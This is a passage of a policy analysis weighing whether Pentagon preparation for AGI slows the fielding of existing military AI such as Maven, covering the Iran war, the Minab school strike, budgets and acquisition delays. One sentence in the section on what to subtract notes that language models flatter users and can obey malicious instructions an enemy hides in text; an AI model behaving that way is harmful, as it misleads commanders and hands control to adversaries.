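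The two cells are also twenty years apart, so part of the saving must come from ordinary improvements, such as faster networks and a digital form that replaces a phone call. Probasco gives much of the credit to direct access to satellite data and to software that moves a request from the analyst to the commander to the gun crew. The critics are right to want more of this useful software, but only some of it is AI.

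Joe O'Callaghan, the now-retired Army colonel who led the work at the corps, gave a smaller estimate. He said on a podcast that, with Maven, a staff a tenth as large could plan an Iraq-sized operation, according to Hvylya, which drew on reporting by *The Economist*. Both estimates could be right, because he was talking about planning a whole operation and Probasco about one targeting cell. But the hundredfold figure is not a good single measure of Maven's effect on staffing.

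Claims about speed have similar weaknesses. An Army official told C4ISRNET in 2024 that the corps could relay a target in under a minute. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster, but doesn't give the timings behind either number. CSIS also relied partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which sells the system. The Pentagon AI chief's more modest claim that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems is easier to believe (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

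The behavior of the soldiers in Probasco's study is better evidence of AI's value than most of these multiples. Some of them doubted at first that AI was useful for artillery, but experience changed their minds. They also learned to switch off an algorithm when they noticed that it had become less accurate. Once, the cause was a change in the weather, and they worked with the developers to fix the problem. The soldiers probably found AI valuable, since they kept using it when it worked and turned it off when it failed.

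### Maven in the Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran that became Maven's largest test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, by the White House's count, they had struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air defense targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven combined information on enemy positions, identified the unit best placed to attack each target, and proposed how to carry out the attack.

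CSIS says the first day's thousand targets were a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. How much of that increase came from AI is hard to know. Katrina Manson, the journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, told Democracy Now! that the thousand targets were "not exclusively down to AI". The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range, and planners had time to prepare the first day's list before the war. Over the following 37 days, the average fell to about 325 targets a day. That average is probably a better measure of what Maven can do once a war is under way, but nobody knows what it would have been without the software.

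If Maven lets a force strike ten times as many targets with the same **accuracy**, the force makes ten times as many mistakes. A 1 percent error rate would mean 130 wrong targets out of 13,000. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, but Klare notes that *The New York Times* and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

On the first morning, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, in what was indisputably a mistake. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts range from 150 to 175. Most of the dead were children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence did not reflect the change.

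How much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school is still unresolved. In March, sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older pictures would have had little reason to suspect a school. In September, Bloomberg reported that an internal review, which the Pentagon has not published, found several causes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists them as flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, so the title, which names only AI, overstates the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*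 (2026).

Two other facts make it harder to blame or clear the software. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025, months before the war, the Pentagon ended its program for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. According to The Decoder, an analyst had also written a note years earlier about changes at the Minab site, but the people choosing targets missed it because the military's systems did not share data. Supporters of faster adoption can fairly say that a better-connected Maven might have shown that note to the person approving the strike, while opponents can fairly say that a slower process might have left time to look for it.

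Evidence from earlier wars is thin too. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after Maven's introduction, but more frequent strikes or looser rules could have caused the rise. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, and Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the United States may not record whether individual strikes used AI. Without such records, even the Pentagon could not tell whether strikes that used AI were more accurate.

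Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in 2019 that shows how image recognition can work while targeting fails. During the raid on the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the people inside died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said he and his two friends were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people using it were wrong about who was inside. The detection would still count as a success in a test of how well the software finds vehicles.

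The military effect of the 13,000 strikes is also uncertain. In July, the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers. A Pentagon watchdog found that Iranian strikes had damaged hundreds of US military and diplomatic buildings and dozens of aircraft (Peck, 2026, *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft*).

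Blaming Maven for this would be unfair, because former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as designed, and no targeting program can fix a war plan that does not lead to victory. But faster targeting helps when a force has more enemy targets than it can process. By July, American planners were running out of targets worth hitting, so processing them faster would have gained little. The same software might be far more useful in a war against China, with thousands of moving ships and launchers.

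### Logistics and maintenance

Horowitz told the Council on Foreign Relations that logistics was the simplest way for AI to change a military, because small savings add up across a huge bureaucracy. Critics who rest their case on logistics need a figure for those savings, but Horowitz gave no measurements, and his *Foreign Affairs* essay with Kahn doesn't include a figure either.

Predictive maintenance is the best-known example. The software compares sensor readings and repair records from many vehicles to find patterns that usually come before a part fails. It then lists the vehicles that mechanics should check first. Done well, this prevents breakdowns and keeps mechanics from replacing good parts just because a replacement is scheduled.

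The value of software that predicts breakdowns depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose a force has 1,000 trucks and 100 of them will break down this month. The software flags 80 of those, but also 5 percent of the 900 healthy ones, or 45, so mechanics have 125 trucks to work on. If each job costs $1,000 and each breakdown would have cost $5,000, the force spends $125,000 to avoid $400,000 of breakdowns. If a breakdown costs only $1,500, it spends $125,000 to avoid $120,000 and loses $5,000. In both cases, a vendor could advertise that the software catches 80 percent of failures.

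Saving money does not necessarily improve readiness, either. A warning about a fuel pump does not put a truck back on the road if the depot has no fuel pumps. To measure the benefit properly, an auditor would compare similar units with and without the software. The audit would record how many vehicles were fit for use each day, how many parts each unit used and how long repairs took, most of which a count of correct predictions would not show.

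### What to subtract

Militaries lose some of AI's benefit to checking its work, and they lose more when people stop checking. An essay republished by Ubirata Online lists the main weaknesses of language models in military use: they make things up, agree too readily with their users, and can follow malicious instructions that an enemy hides in a text. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes research at the Wharton business school in which people went along with an AI's answer even when they knew it was wrong. An Anthropic official also worried that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists, a task the military might be giving it. Probasco's August 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which CSET lists as *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, discusses the longer-term danger to human judgment. The loss of benefit is small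 for a drone, where a mistake often just wastes the drone, and much larger for a target list. An officer who has never built such a list by hand may not notice what is missing from it.

### The cost of waiting

For Ukraine, the effect of delay is easy to estimate. For example, a brigade that launches 1,000 drones a month with average pilots, who hit 20 percent of the time, gets 200 hits. If terminal guidance really hits 80 percent of the time, the brigade misses out on 600 more hits each month it goes without it. If the true rate is 40 percent, it misses out on 200. In both cases, the brigade would lose far more hits from a six-month delay than it could gain by waiting for a slightly better module, provided that it has enough targets.

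An American brigade at peace has no targets to hit, so delaying an AI tool does harm only if a war starts before the tool arrives. If the chance of that is 5 percent, most delays will do no harm and a few will be disastrous. This makes the harm easy to ignore in any one budget year. Advocates of AGI preparation face the same difficulty, since they too are asking for money now to avoid a loss that may never come.

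Maven is a weak example for the critics because the military already uses much of what it offers. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. It started with a reported figure of 20,000 from May 2025 and assumed that the number kept doubling every six months, as Palantir claims. The estimate better reflects how widely Maven has been fielded than how much people use it, but the command that fought the Iran war clearly used it every day. The unused value is more likely to be in units that lack Maven or barely use it.

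Those units would also need time to learn. In 2020 the commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". The corps then improved Maven in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise, and Probasco could not report the 20-person cell until 2023 or 2024. Another corps could skip much of that work by starting with the finished software, but its soldiers would still have to learn for themselves when the algorithms go wrong. A unit that first gets the software in the week a war begins will have to learn this with real targets.

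## How much defense money and attention goes to AGI?

The critics' second claim is that AGI preparation takes up a noticeable amount of scarce resources. Public records of what Congress has ordered and what the Pentagon has asked to buy allow a partial test. The clearest example of AGI preparation in those records is a single committee.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the secretary of defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The law names 11 other members,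 including the deputy chiefs of the services, four under secretaries and the head of the CDAO.

The committee has six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI.
2. Forecast how current models, AI agents, new chips and other technologies could lead to AGI.
3. Assess where adversaries are going with AI, including any attempt of theirs to build AGI.
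4. Study how advanced or general-purpose AI in the department's networks would affect commanders.
5. Write a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with estimates of the money, staff and infrastructure it needs.
6. Analyze the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop ways to defend against it.

The fourth and fifth duties cover general-purpose AI, which the department already uses, so some of the committee's work is to plan for adoption. The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

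Section 1535 provides no money or dedicated staff, so the committee must draw on what the department already has (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). In *The NDAA*, their commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, they worry that the committee's busy members will send subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the hard disagreements for later.

It is unclear whether the committee exists. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the department had set it up on time or held a first meeting. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing happened. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth for a staff-level briefing on the plans within 60 days. No public sign of the committee seems to have appeared since, and the report due in January may be the first.

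By a rough estimate, the committee would need little time or money to do everything the law requires. If each of the 13 named officials spent two hours in every quarterly meeting and four hours preparing for it, each would spend 24 hours a year on the committee, or about 1 percent of a 2,500-hour working year. If ten staff members also worked full-time on the report, at $200,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year.

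The $2 million is a trivial sum for the Pentagon, but losing the people to the committee might matter. Congress provided no staff, so all ten would have to come from other jobs. If they were machine-learning specialists from the office that runs Maven, which already has vacancies, some software would probably arrive later. This is critics' strongest argument against the committee, but it depends on who does the work, which the department has not disclosed.

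The rest of the 2026 act is mostly about existing AI. It contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, by Basumallik and colleagues' count. Two of them put the CDAO in charge of new groups, one to write standards for testing AI models and one to build "sandboxes", which are isolated computing environments where employees can try out AI tools safely. The head of the CDAO is only one of many members of the AGI committee. Section 6601 is harder to classify. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. This guidance protects today's models and would also matter for much more powerful ones.

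Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 act by mid-October 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes one version from the full House and another from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Basumallik and colleagues list AI topics from both chambers' drafts, including autonomous weapons, reports of AI incidents, the use of AI agents and competition between suppliers. None of the topics they list is specifically about AGI, though one, on adversaries' AI, could touch on it.

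### What the budgets buy

An authorization act mainly sets policy, and separate spending laws provide the money. The budget could therefore include money for AGI work even though Section 1535 provides none.

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, which means linking the services' sensors and weapons. It requests another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The department's companion document, *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), explains the parts that depend on one-time money, and its program descriptions never mention AGI or superintelligence. The briefing slides in the department's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) don't mention AGI either.

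The comparison for 2026 is the $13.4 billion request for autonomy and AI. Defense One gives figures for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is one part of the drone effort. The group took over from Replicator, which began in 2023 as a plan to field huge numbers of cheap drones and had stalled by 2025.

| Item | Fiscal year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | 2026 | No dedicated money | AGORA |
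| Autonomy and AI, total request | 2026 | $13.4 billion | MeriTalk |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, budget | 2026 | $225.9 million | Defense One |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, request | 2027 | $54.6 billion | Defense One |
| AI and joint command and control, total request | 2027 | $58.5 billion | Department of War |
| – of which government AI infrastructure | 2027 | $46.0 billion | Department of War |
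| – of which AI in platforms and daily work | 2027 | $6.8 billion | Department of War |
| – of which Maven and the Joint Fires Network | 2027 | $2.3 billion | Department of War |
| – of which AI research | 2027 | $2.2 billion | Department of War |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems, request | 2027 | $54.0 billion | Department of War |
| Defenses against drones, request | 2027 | $20.6 billion | Department of War |
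| "AI-Enabled Deterrence", request | 2027 | $2.4 billion | Department of War |

The table's $54.6 billion for the drone group and $54.0 billion for autonomous systems appear to be largely the same money under different headings. The four listed parts of the AI request add up to $57.3 billion, which is $1.2 billion less than the full request.

The requests for AI and autonomous systems total $112.5 billion, more than eight times the 2026 request, although the categories may not match exactly. An official told reporters that the roughly $70 billion for drones and defenses against them was "all going into existing systems" (DefenseScoop, 2026). His statement directly contradicts the diversion claim, though he was promoting his own budget.

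However, much of the drone money goes to things that aren't AI. Drone Dominance, the largest drone program at $53.6 billion, includes $13.5 billion for logistics such as leased sites and thousands of containers, and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and controls that let unmanned systems work together. A narrower count of existing AI would include only that $4.5 billion, the $6.8 billion for AI in platforms and daily work, and the $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network. That is still $13.6 billion, while the only body explicitly ordered to plan for AGI has no budget.

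### Requested money and spent money

The Pentagon may never get most of the $112.5 billion it requested for AI and autonomous systems. All of the $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure and $39.2 billion of the funds for autonomous systems depend on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In April, Breaking Defense (2026) called the prospects for such bills "dim" because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November. Without the bill, at most $27.3 billion of the request would remain, which is still about twice the 2026 figure.

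The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticized the administration for funding core defense priorities with one-time money. Companies are less willing to build factories when they don't know whether orders will continue the next year. The statement also reports that the department had committed only half of the defense money in the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it.

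The critics' claim about money would be weaker if the offices that buy AI already have money they cannot spend quickly, because taking a few million dollars from an AGI study would not then get tools to units sooner. But the figure covers every kind of defense program, from shipbuilding to barracks, and large contracts take time to negotiate. To apply it to AI, researchers would need to know what share of its AI money the department had committed, by office and by month.

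Military programs that use existing AI can also lack money for reasons unrelated to AGI. If the reconciliation bill fails, a drone program might lose most of its budget. An analyst who saw only the canceled drones and the AGI committee's report might wrongly conclude that preparing for AGI caused the cancellation.

### The classification problem

The figures so far exclude the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the CDAO awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. These are the hardest to classify because the Pentagon wanted tools it could use soon but was buying them from companies that are trying to build AGI.

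If you classify the contracts by what the Pentagon receives, they count as spending on existing AI. The department's own budget book does this, listing GenAI.mil, which runs on these companies' models, under "Applied Artificial Intelligence". The Department of War says the site gives all personnel access to models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A sergeant who uses Gemini to summarize a maintenance manual is using existing AI, regardless of what Google plans to build next.

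If you classify the four contracts by what the sellers are trying to build, up to $800 million counts as AGI spending. That would be 6 percent of the 2026 request for autonomy and AI if the department had spent the full amount in one year. But the department can spend less than the $200 million ceiling on each contract. One of the four sellers, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon over contract terms in February 2026.

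The money would also do little to speed up AGI. xAI was reportedly spending $1 billion a month in 2025, and at that rate a full $200 million would last six days.

The $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, a new program, matters far more. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found that the program's procurement line had no money in 2025 or 2026. The department wants to replace scattered groups of AI chips that offices bought separately with computing centers that the government mostly owns. Some would sit next to regional military headquarters, and others would fit in shipping containers for use near the front.

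AGI's share of the AI request is 79 percent if all of this counts as AGI preparation, but the visible share is close to zero if none of it does. A critic and a defender of AGI preparation could therefore use the same budget book and reach estimates of AGI spending that differ by $46 billion.

It is better to classify a purchase by what the department would do with it if AGI never arrived. The chips would still run Maven and GenAI.mil, and the department justifies buying them by pointing to waste in its current system, so most of the $46.0 billion should be counted as spending on existing AI. The "strategic training core" in the budget is harder to classify, because the military could use it to train image-recognition software on secret satellite pictures or to train a giant general-purpose model of its own.

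If a tenth of the infrastructure money went to training a giant model, that would be $4.6 billion, twice the request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, the tools that critics want to protect. This program is a better place for critics to look for diversion than the steering committee, but they would still have to show that the chips or engineers could otherwise have served existing tools.

Public documents don't show whether the $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" would pay for AGI research, cyber weapons or neither. The department says the money will speed up "disruptive capabilities" and that the details are secret. It is also unclear what the $2.2 billion for AI research would fund, because the budget describes it only as leading-edge work for military and business purposes.

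### Private investment

Private companies spend much more on pursuing AGI than the Pentagon could plausibly be spending on preparing for it. Their spending does not belong in the comparison, because the Pentagon does not control it.

The Pentagon has some ways to direct private investment. Its 2027 request includes $1.0 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would buy into companies and projects that take years to pay off. Possible investments include AI hardware, critical minerals, energy and advanced materials. If the fund bought a stake in a chip company, that money would count as defense spending and raise the same classification problem as the department's own computing centers.

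### The Manhattan Project that Congress did not fund

The largest official proposal for AGI was the Manhattan Project-style program that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for in November 2024. The Commission cannot fund the program itself, so it asked Congress to do so. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give the necessary equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for defense orders.

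A DX rating could have diverted resources directly, causing the kind of delay that critics fear. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before lower-priority ones when they can't meet both on time. If a DX-rated AGI project and a lower-priority drone maker both ordered a chip factory's last batch of processors, the AGI project would get the batch and the drones would have to wait.

Congress did not create the program in the 2026 defense act. The act's most direct response to AGI was the committee without a budget. The 2027 request for AI infrastructure is for computing that the whole department can use, and the department does not describe it as a race to AGI. The request is large enough to invite comparison with the original Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, very roughly $35 billion in today's money.

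The Commission's proposal is therefore good evidence that some people in Washington wanted to put AGI first, but not that the Pentagon did so. The proposal still shaped the argument. Horowitz and Kahn wrote their essay less than a year later, when a crash program was under discussion.

### Hearings and worried officials

Congressional hearings are a weak measure of the Pentagon's attention. Senator Blumenthal told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AGI was "here and now", but that subcommittee does not write the defense budget. Representative Tokuda warned the House's special committee on China about superintelligence, but that committee cannot write laws. Without these hearings, lawmakers would have spent hardly any of the time on getting software onto a military network.

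Officials' beliefs might matter more. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a September survey about humans losing control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of such a disaster has a reason to spend time on it, but the survey measured opinions, not how respondents spend their working hours. People who agreed to respond may also worry about losing control of AI more than their colleagues do.

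### The Super Intelligence Office

The renaming of the CDAO in November 2026 followed Trump's order to use a new term, not a Pentagon decision about military priorities, even though it looks like the strongest sign that the Pentagon's attention has moved to AGI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House presented the order on September 29, together with an agreement with industry. The Treasury, State Department and other agencies have also given their chief AI officers new titles, according to Military AI.

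The website Military AI also summarized the Pentagon's announcement as a change to the office's name and not its mission. The wording seems to be the site's own, but it fits what officials said. According to Newsroom America, Cameron Stanley, who leads the office, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and added, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes". An office turning toward AGI probably wouldn't boast about leaving prototypes behind. The announcement says the office's job is to get AI tools to troops quickly and in large numbers, which is what the critics want.

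Renaming the office required a new logo, web address and social media accounts, and the department planned several weeks of changes to its digital systems. This work probably used a little time that staff could have spent on existing tools, and it did nothing to prepare anyone for AGI.

Outsiders can also now see less of what the office does. Vincent reported in late November that its redesigned website named only Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions had listed other positions and officials. Researchers can no longer use the site to count how many senior people work on Maven and how many on anything more speculative.

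A related White House body could take up more of senior officials' time. In October, Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no authority in law (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of them is apparently Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, who oversees Stanley's office. Working on the Force would leave him less time for Maven. But the government now uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, so we can't tell from the name whether the Force will work on AGI.

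### What nobody outside can count

The most important missing figure is how much time senior leaders spend on AGI. The deputy secretary co-chairs the steering committee and also ordered that Maven become a program of record, so he is the sort of person whose attention critics worry about. His full calendar is not public, and even if it were, an entry labeled "AI strategy" could refer to either AGI or supply software.

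Public budget figures also leave out secret work. The committee has to assess whether adversaries are trying to build AGI, and intelligence agencies may already have analysts on this question, but their number and budget are classified. If an agency moved its best Chinese-speaking machine-learning experts to a group that tracks AGI, its other work could suffer, and the public budget wouldn't show it.

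The January report may provide better evidence, because it has to cover the committee's strategy, including the money, staff and infrastructure that advanced AI would need. If the public version gives figures, they will be the first official estimate of what the Pentagon thinks it should spend. But the law requires the strategy to cover the needs of AI in general, so the department could publish a single total without showing AGI's share. Any new money the department adds through the normal fiscal 2029 budget cycle would not arrive until October 2028, nine months after the committee's mandate ends.

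## What slows the fielding of military AI?

The critics' third claim is that the money, people and attention going to AGI would otherwise get existing tools to units sooner. No one can observe how fielding would have gone without AGI preparation, but auditors, former officials and analysts have written a good deal about why military AI arrives late. If the critics are right, AGI preparation should be making at least some of those causes worse.

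### The diagnosis of August 2025

On August 21, 2025, a week after the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research office, Plumb and Horowitz argued that fielding is slow because the department keeps treating AI as a research project even when a tool is ready for wide use. In their view, the department was still only experimenting under its new contracts with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even in areas with proven results.

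They expected the move to make this worse. The military would take it as a sign that AI was not ready, and the CDAO's work would have to go through the normal administrative and budget process, which had slowed adoption before. Pentagon officials had promised that the move would add no layers of review.

Plumb and Horowitz also complained of a false choice between adopting AI quickly and using it responsibly. They wrote that the Pentagon already had rules on human oversight and accountability, and that people who delayed projects out of concern about military AI misunderstood those rules.

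Horowitz and Plumb's article never mentions AGI. It attributes slow adoption in the Pentagon, where both had worked, to other causes. Horowitz was probably already thinking about AGI, since he published *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* with Kahn about a month later. The omission therefore suggests that he did not consider AGI planning one of the main causes of slow adoption there. But the article is short and responds to one reorganization, so AGI may still have played a part.

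### Where the time goes

Military AI needs data that different offices keep in separate systems. In May 2021, the Pentagon told its services and agencies to catalog their data and how others could get access to it. Almost five years later, in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth ordered the services and agencies to hand over their catalogs within 30 days. He also required officials who refuse a CDAO request for data to justify the refusal to the research chief within seven days.

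Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's contracts with vendors often fail to secure data rights, so it cannot train AI on records of its own operations. Kane spent nine years with the government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, and Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group.

Old networks make it harder to use the available data. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that most AI programs get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. At that stage, they have to connect to systems that were not designed for AI.

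Buying the tool is slow too. The budget cycle can add two years, and contracting causes further delay. Many AI companies charge by use, and Kane and Chaudhry say the department has too few acquisition officers who can write usage-based contracts instead of fixed-price ones. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but saw its contract law and buying procedures as among the biggest obstacles. They wanted the department to award contracts promptly and let them change the product as they learn, whereas traditional defense contracts fix the requirements in advance.

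The Defense Department may also be repeating its mistakes. Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that department policy did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases. A buyer who discovers a bad contract term therefore has no duty to warn the next buyer.

Security approval comes on top of all this. Kane and Chaudhry give the following times.

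| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Security clearance for a new engineer | Most of a year |
| Authorization to operate for one system | 12 to 18 months |
| Accreditation of a Pentagon-owned computing facility | 6 to 18 months |
| Accreditation when the facility is classified or complex | More than 2 years |

Adding these delays together would overstate the total wait, because they can overlap. An engineer can wait for a clearance while an official reviews the software. Congress has tried to shorten software reviews by having each service accept the others' approvals. But in a mid-2026 survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite, no department decision-maker reported getting an authorization in under six months. Accepting another service's approval often still meant repeating the whole review.

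An authorizing official judges whether software endangers the network, but other people must test whether it works, and the Pentagon has lost many of the people who could do that. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the department's independent testing office to cut its staff roughly in half within seven days. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. In the most recent public test results for Maven, from 2024, the system correctly identified 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

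Having too few testers can speed up fielding at first, because nobody holds a tool back, but it causes delay later if soldiers don't trust a tool that no one has properly tested. McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, wrote in *Stars and Stripes* in December 2025 that people will work around AI they do not trust. He wanted the military to build AI into its doctrine and training, and to test it under realistic conditions, so that users learn how it fails before they depend on it.

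The department has difficulty training the right people because it has not worked out who they are. It told GAO that it would assign codes to its AI jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to define its AI workforce fully. GAO's recommendation was still open in May 2026.

McSpadden considered computing capacity the biggest constraint. Some offices had plenty of the chips that run AI models, others had few, and nobody fully knew who needed what. He offered no measurements, but the Pentagon requested $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure a few months later, which suggests that its leaders also saw a shortage.

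The department has also repeatedly reorganized the offices that are supposed to fix these problems. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the department set up a joint AI center in 2018 and closed it in 2022, when the CDAO took over. It has since moved and renamed the CDAO. For some months after a reorganization, staff have to find out who approves what, and managers hesitate to hire for jobs that might move, though the change can still be worth the trouble.

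### What dropping AGI work would free

Several of these problems are older than the current excitement about AGI. The order to catalog data dates from 2021, and Bowne did his research between 2019 and early 2023. If the Pentagon stopped planning for AGI, the Air Force would not gain the rights to a contractor's data, and a contracting officer who has only bought at fixed prices would not learn to buy any other way.

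AGI preparation competes more directly for specialists and computing. The resulting delay depends on how many specialists it takes. Suppose an office has 20 reviewers who each finish one security review a month, and 20 new systems arrive every month. If one reviewer leaves to work on an AGI report, the other 19 fall behind by one system a month. After a year, there is a backlog of 12 systems, and a new system waits about 19 days longer than before.

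If the office lost half its reviewers, as the testing office lost about half its staff, the remaining 10 would fall behind by 10 systems a month. After a year, 120 systems would be waiting, which is a full year's work for them. A loss this large would make the shortage of reviewers the main cause of delay, while a smaller one would only be a nuisance.

The example assumes that any reviewer can replace any other. If the person who leaves for the AGI report is the only one who understands how to test AI agents, every agent might be delayed until that person returns. But there is much better public evidence of staff cuts than of anyone leaving for AGI work.

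### Two programs with deadlines

Plumb and Horowitz gave one example of the department moving quickly. Combined Joint All Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is a program to modernize the centers where American commanders watch a region and run operations in it. Its software combines data from many sources so that staff can understand them and act faster. According to Plumb and Horowitz, the program had attracted widespread criticism but then produced a first usable version in 18 months, and the department had deployed it around the world six months later.

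They credited the way people worked. Officers who would use the software dealt directly with engineers and senior Pentagon leaders. The team built the software in short rounds and changed the centers' procedures along with it. The CDAO, which then still reported to the deputy secretary, led the effort.

Plumb used to run the CDAO, so she has reason to think well of it. The department calls the first version a "minimum viable capability", which is a modest standard. The article has no figures for how much faster or more accurate the centers became. Still, the program went from being troubled to being used worldwide in two years, which is quick when a single security approval can take more than a year.

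The example partly supports the critics' point about attention. If CJADC2 needed senior leaders to meet its engineers and settle disputes, anything that takes up much of those leaders' time could slow the next such program. The AGI committee's quarterly meetings alone would take too little time to have that effect.

The Replicator drone program shows that a leader's attention is not always enough to field systems on time. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had created the CDAO, announced the program in August 2023 and championed it personally. She promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Press reports later that year put the number fielded in the hundreds.

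The Pentagon kept many details of Replicator secret, so outsiders can't say how much of the shortfall came from factories, software or contracts. Drones, unlike chatbots, also have to be manufactured. The program missed its target about a month before *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* appeared, but Horowitz and Kahn did not use it as an example of a program that AGI had slowed down, though it would have been an obvious one.

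### The push of 2026

In 2026, attention to AGI and pressure to adopt existing AI rose together. Congress had just ordered the AGI committee and forecasters were predicting superintelligence sooner than before, while Hegseth was trying to force AI into every part of the department. If attention to AGI seriously harms adoption, some of that harm should have been visible then.

Hegseth's January 9 strategy does not mention AGI. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and listed seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader who had to report progress monthly. One project uses AI agents to help plan and run battles. Another aims to turn intelligence about enemy weapons into new American weapons in hours instead of years. All seven had to show something to their first users within six months.

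Hegseth also tried to remove the causes of delay. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. Military exercises that made no serious use of AI could lose funding. The CDAO had to arrange with vendors for the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment", by which he presumably meant AI that does not do quite what its users want.

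President Trump followed on June 5 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), in which he blamed slow adoption on earlier administrations' bureaucracy and the government's dependence on single vendors. He gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. He also asked for a training curriculum, common methods for testing AI and a plan to expand secure computing. The public text doesn't mention AGI either.

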